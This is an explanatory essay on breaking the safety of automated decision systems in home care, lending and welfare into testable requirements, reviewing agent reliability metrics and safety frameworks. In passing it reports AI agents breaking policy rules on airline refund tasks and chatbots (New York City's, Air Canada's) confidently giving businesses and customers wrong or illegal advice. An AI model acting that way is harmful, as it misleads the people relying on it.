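# Dividing the safety of automated decision systems into separate requirements in health, finance and public policy

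## What a safety requirement is for an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person, together with the staff and procedures around it. Governments, lenders and health services use such systems to decide how much care someone receives, whether to approve a loan, or who must repay a benefit. The affected person is the patient, loan applicant or claimant the decision is about. The user is the clinician, loan officer or caseworker who operates the system or acts on its output. The demand that these systems be "safe" is too vague for engineers to test or regulators to enforce, so someone must break it down into statements that a test can show to be true or false.

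The software need not involve artificial intelligence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, from hand-written rules to neural networks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a program that rejects applicants under 18, because a regulation sets that age and no judgement is involved, but includes one that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent.

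### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Publicly funded home care for older Australians is a current example from health care. Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each applicant and entered the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the assessor cannot change the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called this arrangement unreasonable and asked for the law to be changed so that assessors can override the algorithm's result, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

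In finance, the German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether a consumer will repay a loan, and passes them to lenders. In public policy, Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income a person had declared with an average drawn from tax records, and automated every step from that comparison to the debt notice. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* (2023) contrasts Robodebt with the country's disability insurance scheme, where software proposed a support package for each person but an official could change it and had to approve it.

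Robodebt made decisions, while the disability software only gave advice. Many systems are harder to classify, because their role depends on what the people who use their output can do with it and what they actually do. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under European data protection law.

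California has written a similar idea into a test. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the three conditions a person must meet to count as involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have to comply from January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). An Australian aged-care assessor, however expert, would fail the test because they lack the authority to change the decision. The override that the Ombudsman wants would make that tool advisory. The government instead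 plans a review route for exceptional circumstances, which EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) expects in January 2027, but the tool would still make the decision because the review would come afterwards.

Safety requirements also apply to systems that only advise, because advice can still do damage. The Canadian directive is broader than the definition at the head of this section and covers even a summary of the file that an officer reads before deciding.

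### The terms, in one worked example

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 claims for home care a year. A caseworker visits each claimant and records what the person can and cannot do. Software scores the record and returns an approval or a refusal, and the agency sends a letter. Every year the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 eligible people.

"Wrongly" here means that independent clinicians, given enough time and applying the programme's own rules, would have found these 1,000 people eligible. Real agencies seldom have such a standard, and the two sides in a dispute may not agree on which people were wrongly refused. Until that disagreement is settled, nobody can count the wrongful refusals. When Missouri changed the scoring algorithm for its home care in October 2024, a state spokesperson said that nearly 8,000 people could lose their care over the following year. KBIA's *Missourians with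 disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care* (2024) reports the health department's view that the change removes people who do not truly need the service. The head of a centre that supports 370 people expected 18 per cent of them to lose it, most of them while still in need.

A *harm* is an unwanted outcome that affects someone severely enough to count as a safety matter. The severity threshold comes from *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016). For example, a claimant who falls in the bath because no carer came has suffered a harm, but one whose approval letter arrives two days late probably has not.

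A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Suppose the agency's software counts any adult relative at the claimant's address as a carer. This does no harm if the relative is at home and able to help, but if the relative works long shifts or is also frail, the claimant is refused support and has no one to help them.

*Risk* is the expected harm from unwanted outcomes when their probabilities are known. If half of the agency's claims come from eligible people, 1,000 of the 50,000 eligible claimants, or 2 per cent, are wrongly refused. The average risk to an eligible claimant is therefore 2 per cent of the harm caused by a wrongful refusal.

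*Epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle reduce. For example, the Ombudsman's investigation of the Australian tool did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, according to SocialMag, so it does not show how often the tool assigns older people to the wrong funding level. An independent clinical study, which the Ombudsman recommends, could narrow the range of plausible error rates.

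A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what the system must or must not do to keep harm acceptable. A *mechanism* is a technical or organisational measure meant to make the system meet a requirement. People often confuse the two. "A caseworker must review every refusal" describes a mechanism, though it sounds like a safety requirement. A caseworker could review every refusal and still confirm all 1,000 mistakes. Official rules often prescribe mechanisms anyway, perhaps because an inspector can check them more easily than outcomes. For example, the Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels.

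### Why average accuracy is not a safety requirement

If the home-care agency makes no other mistakes, it decides 99 per cent of its claims correctly. That figure is inadequate as a safety requirement, even though it is testable and sounds good.

One reason is that it treats all errors as equal. Write $n_r$ for the number of wrongful refusals, $n_a$ for the number of wrongful approvals and $N$ for the number of decisions. Then

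$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{n_r + n_a}{N}$$

and a wrongful refusal counts for exactly as much as a wrongful approval. An agency that gave care to 1,000 people whom the rules exclude, and refused nobody who was eligible, would also score 99 per cent. It would have wasted money. The agency in the example has left 1,000 people without help in washing, eating or taking their medicine.

Wrongful refusals also differ in how much harm they do. Australia's home-care programme has eight levels of support, worth from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year, and a mistake of one level can cost a person roughly 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. At those rates, 1,000 people wrongly refused any support would lose between 11 million and 78 million dollars' worth of care a year, depending on the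 levels they should have received, but the system's accuracy figure would be the same.

An obvious repair is to give each kind of error its own cost, $c_r$ for a refusal and $c_a$ for an approval, and to minimise the average cost per decision:

$$\frac{c_r\,n_r + c_a\,n_a}{N}$$

This is an improvement, but someone has to decide how much harm each kind of error does, and a lender, a loan applicant and the wider public would each choose different numbers. The other defect also remains, because an average doesn't show who bears the errors.

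Suppose that 2,000 of the agency's 50,000 eligible claimants have uncommon neurological diseases. If the 1,000 wrongful refusals were spread evenly, about 40 of these people would be refused. If 600 of the refusals fell on this group instead, 30 per cent of its members would lose their care, compared with less than 1 per cent of the other eligible claimants. Accuracy is 99 per cent in both cases, and the average cost is also the same, provided that the formula gives every refusal the same cost.

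Accuracy also doesn't show whether errors repeat. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Two agents can have the same success rate even if one always fails on certain tasks and the other fails at random. A claimant refused by chance may succeed by applying again, but one refused because of a faulty rule will be refused every time.

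Accuracy still matters. An agency that decided only 70 per cent of claims correctly should not be deciding claims at all. But even a highly accurate system can cause harms that hardly anyone would accept.

### From a goal to evidence

Four properties cover much of what accuracy leaves out. Consistency means that the system gives the same decision when a case is repeated or when two cases are alike in every relevant respect. Harm avoidance means that the system does not choose actions with unacceptable consequences for anyone, even if its average performance is good. Rare-condition reliability means that the system behaves acceptably in cases that are unusual or absent from the data used to build it. Feedback is information from users, affected people or later outcomes that can change a decision or the system itself.

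This list is one of several ways to divide safety into requirements. Rabanser and colleagues also list four requirements, but theirs are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They do not include feedback from the people affected. The aim of the Canadian directive is decisions that are efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable.

Any safety property is only a step between a goal and something an agency can demonstrate. The goal might be that no decision about home care seriously harms anyone. A property is one aspect of that goal, and a testable requirement specifies which people it covers, what to measure and what result counts as a pass. A mechanism is meant to ensure that the system meets the requirement. Evidence shows whether the system meets it in use, not just that the mechanism exists.

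The Australian tool shows how a chain can look complete and still have a gap in its evidence. The chain has a mechanism for consistency: according to the Hindustan Times article, the government removed the power to override the tool so that thousands of older people would get consistent results. The tool also combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each of them validated. But each instrument has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. As of April 2026, nobody had published a study of whether the combined result, on which the decisions rest, predicts the care that people turn out to need.

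The hypothetical agency might have the following chain for each property. The thresholds are illustrations. Engineering alone cannot determine them, because they depend on how much harm a society will tolerate.

| Property | Testable requirement | A mechanism that could serve it | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | When a different caseworker reassesses 1,000 claimants whose circumstances have not changed, at least 990 get the same decision | One interview script and fixed scoring rules | Results of the paired assessments |
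| Harm avoidance | Of eligible claimants who cannot eat, use the toilet or take medicine without help, the agency wrongly refuses no more than 1 in 1,000 | No refusal in this group unless a clinician agrees | Independent clinical audit of decisions in this group |
| Rare-condition reliability | Of eligible claimants whose condition appears in fewer than 50 of the past cases behind the software, the agency wrongly refuses no more than 2 per cent, the average for all eligible claimants | Abstention: the software declines to decide and passes the claim to a person | Independent audit of such claims, pooled over several years |
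| Feedback | After a successful appeal the agency corrects the decision within 14 days, and within 90 days it rechecks every refusal that rested on the same rule | An appeals office that can search past decisions by the rule applied | Dated records from appeal to correction |

A system can meet one requirement and fail another. The faulty rule about adult relatives could produce all 1,000 wrongful refusals and still pass the consistency test, because it would refuse the same people every time. The feedback requirement would catch the rule, but only after one of those people had appealed and won.

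Deliberate attacks on the system fall outside all four properties. A claimant who has learned which answers trigger an approval, or an intruder who alters the records, adapts to the agency's defences, whereas illness and clerical error do not. Testing against attackers therefore requires different methods, and the Canadian directive has a separate security clause. Rabanser and colleagues also leave out adversaries and measure behaviour under natural variation and accidental faults.

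## The case for measuring separate properties

Suppose the home-care agency's accuracy falls from 99 to 98 per cent in a year. Managers can see from the figure that something has gone wrong, but not what to fix. If caseworkers have begun to score similar claimants differently, the agency needs a tighter interview script. If the software is misjudging a disease that was rare in its earlier cases, its developers need more data or a rule for when the software should abstain. If the extra mistakes affect people who cannot eat without help, a clinician should check any refusal of their claims before the letter goes out. People who want to divide safety into measured properties argue that each of these failures needs its own test, so that the agency can give each result to someone able to improve it.

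Much of the case for measuring separate properties comes from older branches of engineering. The US aviation regulator aims for at most one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. Rabanser and colleagues compared practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control, and found that engineers in all four fields shared the same four concerns. They call these consistency (whether a system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail) and safety (how bad its failures are), and propose tests of each for AI agents.

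An organisation could use the results as conditions for deployment, for example by keeping an agent in a pilot until it reaches separate minimum scores for consistency and safety. Rabanser and colleagues would set higher standards for more autonomous agents, because when a person reviews an agent's output, they can catch some of its mistakes. They argue that an agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. By that reasoning, Australia's aged-care tool, whose results assessors cannot change, should meet a higher standard than the disability software whose proposals an official had to approve.

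One objection is that better systems will make separate tests unnecessary, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Researchers can test whether the other properties improve along with accuracy, which is what matters in practice.

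### Twelve metrics for four dimensions

Each dimension has two to four metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better, so a high score for harm severity means the harm was mild.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
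| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy survives when someone rewords the request |
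| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when they happen |

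To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each of $T$ tasks several times and write $\hat p_t$ for the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$. The variance of a yes-or-no result is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Each task's score is 1 minus the variance divided by that maximum, which is the same as 1 minus four times the variance. The metric is the average score over all tasks:

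$$C_{\text{out}} = 1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$$

An agent with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on three tasks gets consistency scores of 0.64, 0 and 1, which average about 0.55. The task it never completes scores highest because a system that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric this way to keep it separate from accuracy. They argue that consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones because engineers can find them and guard against them. But this does little to help claimants whom a faulty rule refuses every time, so readers should consider the consistency score together with the accuracy score.

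The metric is also crude when the number of runs is small. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly into successes and failures, and its average score over five runs is 0.2.

Prompt robustness compares the agent's accuracy on the original requests, $\text{Acc}_0$, with its accuracy on paraphrases that have the same meaning, $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$:

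$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

If an agent decides 80 of 100 claims correctly in their original wording and 60 after the rewording, it scores 0.75. Because the formula compares totals, it can miss changes in individual cases. Suppose the agent gets claims 1 to 80 right in the original wording and claims 21 to 100 right after the rewording. Its accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so it scores a perfect 1, although the rewording changed the decision on 40 claims. An agency that wants to treat like cases alike would have to compare the decisions claim by claim.

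The Brier score tests whether an agent's confidence is a useful warning. For each task, $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{(y_1-c_1)^2+\dots+(y_T-c_T)^2}{T}$$

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that review computer code. The first always reports 70 per cent confidence, while the second reports 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. If both are right in 70 per cent of cases, the first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which reviews to check. Measured as one minus the Brier score, where higher is better, the first agent scores 0.79 and the second about 0.97. The difference matters for abstention, because an agency can send only the doubtful claims to a caseworker if the software's confidence separates them from the rest.

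### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks its rules with how serious the breaches are:

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Here $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a breach. For each task with a breach, a judge grades the severity of what went wrong, and the worst grade gets a weight of 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average of these weights. The product in the formula is therefore the risk, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by its average severity.

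Rabanser and colleagues also publish an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because the worst harms are rare and an average would hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. If safety were included and the other three dimensions each scored 0.8, a fall in safety from 0.99 to 0.90 would lower the average by only about 0.02, even though the expected harm had grown tenfold. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so an agent cannot make up for a loss of safety by becoming more consistent.

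The same argument counts against the safety score, which is also an average. Two agents that each carry out 1,000 tasks could both score 0.99 if one committed 10 high-severity breaches and the other committed 40 low-severity ones. At a benefits agency, the first might leave 10 people without care, while the second might send 40 letters with a wrong reference number. Rabanser and colleagues also publish compliance and harm severity separately, and a buyer would need both figures to tell these agents apart.

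### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, taken from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The second was 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds under the company's policy. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers left out 24 in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys.

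Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In another round, the researchers simulated a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in one of every five calls to outside tools. In a further round, they changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the agent's work for rule violations and graded their severity.

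Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, and no company differed clearly from the others.

Outcome consistency was low throughout, as agents that could complete a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which would make it harder for an auditor to reconstruct how the agent reached a decision. Cost and computing effort also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

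Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets a full consistency score on those tasks. The researchers offer a similar explanation for models that became more consistent as GAIA's questions got harder. Before choosing a small model for its consistency, an agency should therefore check whether it consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the tasks it will be given.

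The models were robust to faults and changed formats but differed widely in how they handled paraphrases. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the wording changed, but several lost a good deal on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different web search. The good results for faults call for some caution because each simulated fault allowed up to three retries. At the published settings, these would clear almost nine faults in ten, so only about 2 per cent of calls ended in a lasting failure. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their changes to the environment covered only some of those that agents meet in use.

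Predictability improved in that recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, although overconfidence remained common on the airline tasks. The models made less progress in discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they would fail. It generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, setting aside the cases in which an agent reported the least confidence was, for most models, no better than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Relying on abstention is therefore risky, because software that cannot identify its own doubtful cases will pass the wrong ones to a person.

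Safety improved more clearly. The newest leading models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and most of the remaining breaches had low or medium severity. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

The overall score rose only slightly, partly because of how it was built. It leaves out safety, one of the areas with the clearest progress, and two of the three robustness metrics were already so close to 1 that they could rise very little. The individual results are better evidence for measuring properties separately. Calibration and safety improved while outcome consistency hardly changed, and a single score for accuracy, or even for reliability, would not have shown that difference.

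### How far the results carry

None of the tasks was a medical, credit or benefits decision. The airline refunds come closest, since the agent applies a written policy to one person's file, but a wrong refund is much easier to correct than months without care. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also tested the models with only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a different set might change the results. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

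The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong. They also come from only 130 runs per model, five for each of 26 airline tasks. A serious failure that happens once in 1,000 runs would have about a 12 per cent chance of appearing in that many.

Rabanser and colleagues claim that their metrics could have given early warning of real failures, including that of a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They argue that a calibration test would have exposed the chatbot's overconfidence and that asking it the same question repeatedly would have produced different answers. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failure afterwards and did not run the tests on the chatbot.

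An agency that copied the method would also need a trustworthy answer key. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all the agents scored better on predictability and safety in the 26 sound airline tasks than in the full set. An agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. In home care, where clinicians and officials may disagree about who is eligible, a poor score could reflect a fault in the key rather than in the software. Outcome consistency is less exposed to this problem when the decision is yes or no, because whether repeated decisions match doesn't depend on the key.

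The researchers also warn that developers could tune a system to score well without fixing its underlying faults, and that an organisation could treat good scores as enough to justify deployment when they are only a minimum. Some critics go further, arguing that safety is a property of the whole system, including its staff and procedures, and that no set of scores for the software can establish it.

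### Where other frameworks place the four properties

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides trustworthy AI into seven characteristics. A "valid and reliable" system does its intended job, and a "safe" one does not endanger people, property or the environment. "Secure and resilient" covers attacks and unexpected events, while "accountable and transparent" covers who answers for the system and what people can find out about it. The other three concern explanation, privacy and fairness. NIST treats being valid and reliable as the foundation because it considers a system that does not do its job reliably to be untrustworthy, whatever its other merits.

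These characteristics are part of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary, unlike the binding rules in some sectors. NIST is revising it, according to the framework's web page, but the January 2023 version was still current in October 2026.

NIST's list is broader than Rabanser and colleagues' but much less exact. It gives definitions but no formulas, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement in each setting. NIST also cautions that organisations cannot ensure trustworthiness by addressing the characteristics one at a time, since improving one may weaken another. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. Measuring both properties can reveal this conflict, but someone still has to decide whether to accept less privacy or less accuracy.

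The Alan Turing Institute in Britain has its own set of goals, known as SAFE-D. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) sets developers five goals: safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and a group that covers data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. It divides each goal into properties that a project or system should have. Those under safety are sustainability, security, robustness, reliability and accuracy. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, describes how a team could use goals of this kind. The team chooses its goals and the properties they require, builds those properties into the system, and collects evidence in a structured argument that affected people can read. This argument is similar to a safety case, but it also covers fairness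 and accountability.

The table shows where each framework places the four properties of an automated decision system. The matches are approximate because the frameworks divide the properties differently.

| Property | Rabanser and colleagues | NIST | SAFE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Consistency; also prompt robustness, when two requests differ only in wording | Valid and reliable | Safety, under reliability |
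| Harm avoidance | Safety | Safe | Safety, under accuracy, where developers can give costlier errors more weight |
| Rare-condition reliability | Robustness, for the changes tested; predictability, for knowing when to abstain | Valid and reliable, under robustness; secure and resilient | Safety, under robustness |
| Feedback | No metric | Accountable and transparent, which supports redress; monitoring in use, under valid and reliable | Safety, under sustainability, which includes involving affected people; accountability, which includes redress |

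Even the word "reliability" has different meanings in different frameworks. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as one part of reliability. NIST lists the two side by side, while SAFE-D makes reliability a part of safety and defines it as the system behaving exactly as its designers intended. By that definition, software that refuses everyone with an adult relative at home is reliable if its designers wrote the rule on purpose. A hospital or benefits agency buying a "reliable" system should ask the supplier which meaning it is using.

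The table does not cover some concerns. In the home-care example, most of the wrongful refusals could fall on people with uncommon neurological diseases. Under the four properties, this is a failure of rare-condition reliability. NIST and the SAFE-D researchers could also consider it unfair, and they would still object if the group were common and well represented in the software's data. Rabanser and colleagues place fairness, transparency and accountability outside their scope.

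The largest gap in the agent metrics is that they leave out feedback from affected people. The simulated airline customer can answer questions and confirm a booking, but cannot appeal against a refusal or have the policy corrected for the next customer. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations report incidents and learn from them, but none of the twelve metrics measures whether they do, so an agency with no appeals office could get a perfect score on all of them.

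One of their examples shows what this leaves out. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, so he went to a tribunal, which held the company responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case mainly as a failure of predictability, because the chatbot gave wrong information with no sign of doubt. Better calibration might have prevented the mistake, but once the customer had relied on the advice, he needed someone with the power to correct the airline's decision.

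## The case for starting from harms

An agency that starts with a list of properties can miss any harm the list does not cover. The twelve agent metrics, for example, do not cover a refusal that nobody can appeal. An agency can instead start with what could happen to the affected person and work back to what the system must do to prevent it. One version of this approach comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and engineers developed the other while investigating missile and aircraft accidents.

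### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories. They argued that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes the principles easier to understand. Varshney and Alemzadeh take their definition of safety from this work. Under that definition, a system becomes safer as its designers reduce both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it.

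The second half of the definition matters because engineers seldom know the probabilities. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) compares most engineering to choosing between two dinner parties, where nobody can calculate the odds as they could at roulette. He thinks this is partly because people react to new designs in unforeseen ways. Drivers whose cars had better brakes, for instance, drove faster or braked later.

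Hansson uses an imaginary ship to show why a low calculated risk is not the same as safety. The builder has a convincing analysis that the ship will almost certainly never sink. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save, and the money would save more lives elsewhere. Hansson argues that the engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. By the same reasoning, a home-care agency that has improved its software should still keep its appeals office open.

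The argument sets no obvious limit on safeguards, since any calculation may be wrong and any ship could carry one more. Hansson gives no formula for how much protection is enough and leaves that to the engineer's ethical judgement.

### What a low average error leaves open

Developers usually build a machine-learning model by minimising its average error on past cases. Write $x_i$ for what the model is told about case $i$, $y_i$ for the right answer, $h(x_i)$ for the model's answer and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the mistake is. With $m$ past cases, the developers look for the model $h$ that makes this average as small as possible:

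$$R_{\text{emp}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a system with a small average error on past cases can still be unsafe. One is that the past cases may differ from those the system will handle in use, a problem known as distribution shift. When Varshney's team predicted which IBM employees would resign, some of the best predictors were contract terms that required the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. Once those terms expired, the predictors would mislead the company.

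Even when the past cases are typical, some rare kinds may be missing. The IBM researchers describe an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and had no counterpart in the data. A model still produces an answer for such a person, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions rather than on evidence.

An average error rate is also a reliable guide only over many cases. Suppose a small clinic uses a model that is wrong for 2 per cent of patients. The error rate will settle near 2 per cent over many thousands of patients, but the clinic sees only 50 a year. Even if the model is the best anyone could build, the clinic has about an 8 per cent chance of three or more mistakes in a year, at least three times the expected rate.

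The last gap is that a standard loss depends only on the model's answer and the right answer, whereas the harm from a mistake also depends on who the person is, as with refusals of home care. The developers could make the loss depend on the input $x$ too, but they would first have to find out how much mistakes harm different people.

Varshney and Alemzadeh limit safety concerns to outcomes that harm people severely and immediately. They exclude a misdirected job advertisement, even if it might eventually leave someone with a worse job, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical, but they include loan decisions. That boundary is debatable, since the harm from a refused loan or care package may also take months to appear.

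### Four strategies, applied to loans and patients

Möller and Hansson's four categories are inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh translate each into machine learning.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that have a causal link to the outcome. They worked on loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname strongly indicates religion and caste. Using the surname made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but its decisions less fair. Removing the surname may not remove the hazard, because other details on the form may also reveal religion and caste. Varshney and Alemzadeh also reject after-the-fact explanations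 of models that nobody can read, because these explanations are not the rules the models used.

*Safety reserves* are spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its engineers expect, and air traffic controllers keep a minimum distance between aircraft. The first reserve is a ratio and the second a difference. To apply the idea to a model, write $\theta$ for conditions that the developers cannot know in advance, $R(h,\theta)$ for the risk of model $h$ under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ for the risk of the best model that anyone could have chosen with $\theta$ known. The developers then choose $h$ to keep one of these quantities small:

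$$\max_{\theta}\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\theta}\bigl(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

Suppose a mortgage lender measures harm by the number of borrowers per 1,000 who lose their homes, and doesn't know whether there will be a recession in the coming years.

| | Ordinary years | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 2 | 5 |
| Model A | 2 | 15 |
| Model B | 3 | 7 |

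If all the lender's past cases come from ordinary years, minimising the average error selects model A. In a recession, however, model A causes three times as much harm as necessary, or 10 extra lost homes per 1,000 borrowers. Model B never causes more than 1.5 times as much harm as necessary, or 2 extra lost homes per 1,000 borrowers. Both versions of the formula therefore favour model B, and the lender doesn't need to know how likely a recession is.

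The protection covers only conditions that the lender thought to include. Hansson notes that engineers also use safety factors to guard against unknown ways of failing and against their own mistakes. The formula provides no such protection, because nobody can calculate $R(h,\theta)$ for a $\theta$ that nobody has imagined.

Varshney and Alemzadeh propose another reserve for fairness, under which the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a religious minority, may be at most 5/4 of everyone else's. If the home-care agency treated claimants with uncommon neurological diseases as a protected group, the ratio would be 36, because it wrongly refused 30 per cent of eligible claimants with those diseases and 0.83 per cent of other eligible claimants. The comparison has to be made per person, but the published formula adds up each group's harm without dividing by the group's size. If the agency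 wrongly refused 500 of the 2,000 people with uncommon diseases and 500 of the other 48,000, the formula would give a ratio of 1 and the agency would pass.

*Safe failure* means that a system does no harm when it stops working as intended. When a surgical robot malfunctions, the team can switch to ordinary surgery, restart the machine or reschedule the operation. Similarly, a model that makes decisions can abstain.

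*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that a hospital could simulate rare events, such as a noisy sensor or a wrong command from a novice surgeon, before it relies on a robot. They also want developers to publish data as well as code, since a model's behaviour depends on both. Publishing data is harder in medicine and lending than elsewhere, because the data are people's health and credit records.

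### Accidents in which every part worked

The other version of the argument is known as system safety. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and one of its pioneers, describes its origins in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The US Air Force had long blamed pilots for most of its crashes. Its first intercontinental missiles had no pilots, yet four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos within 18 months of the missiles entering service.

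One silo was lost because of the counterweights on its elevator. They were suitable for raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, which was the only task the designers had considered. In a test, the crew also had to lower the missile with its fuel still on board. The drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell.

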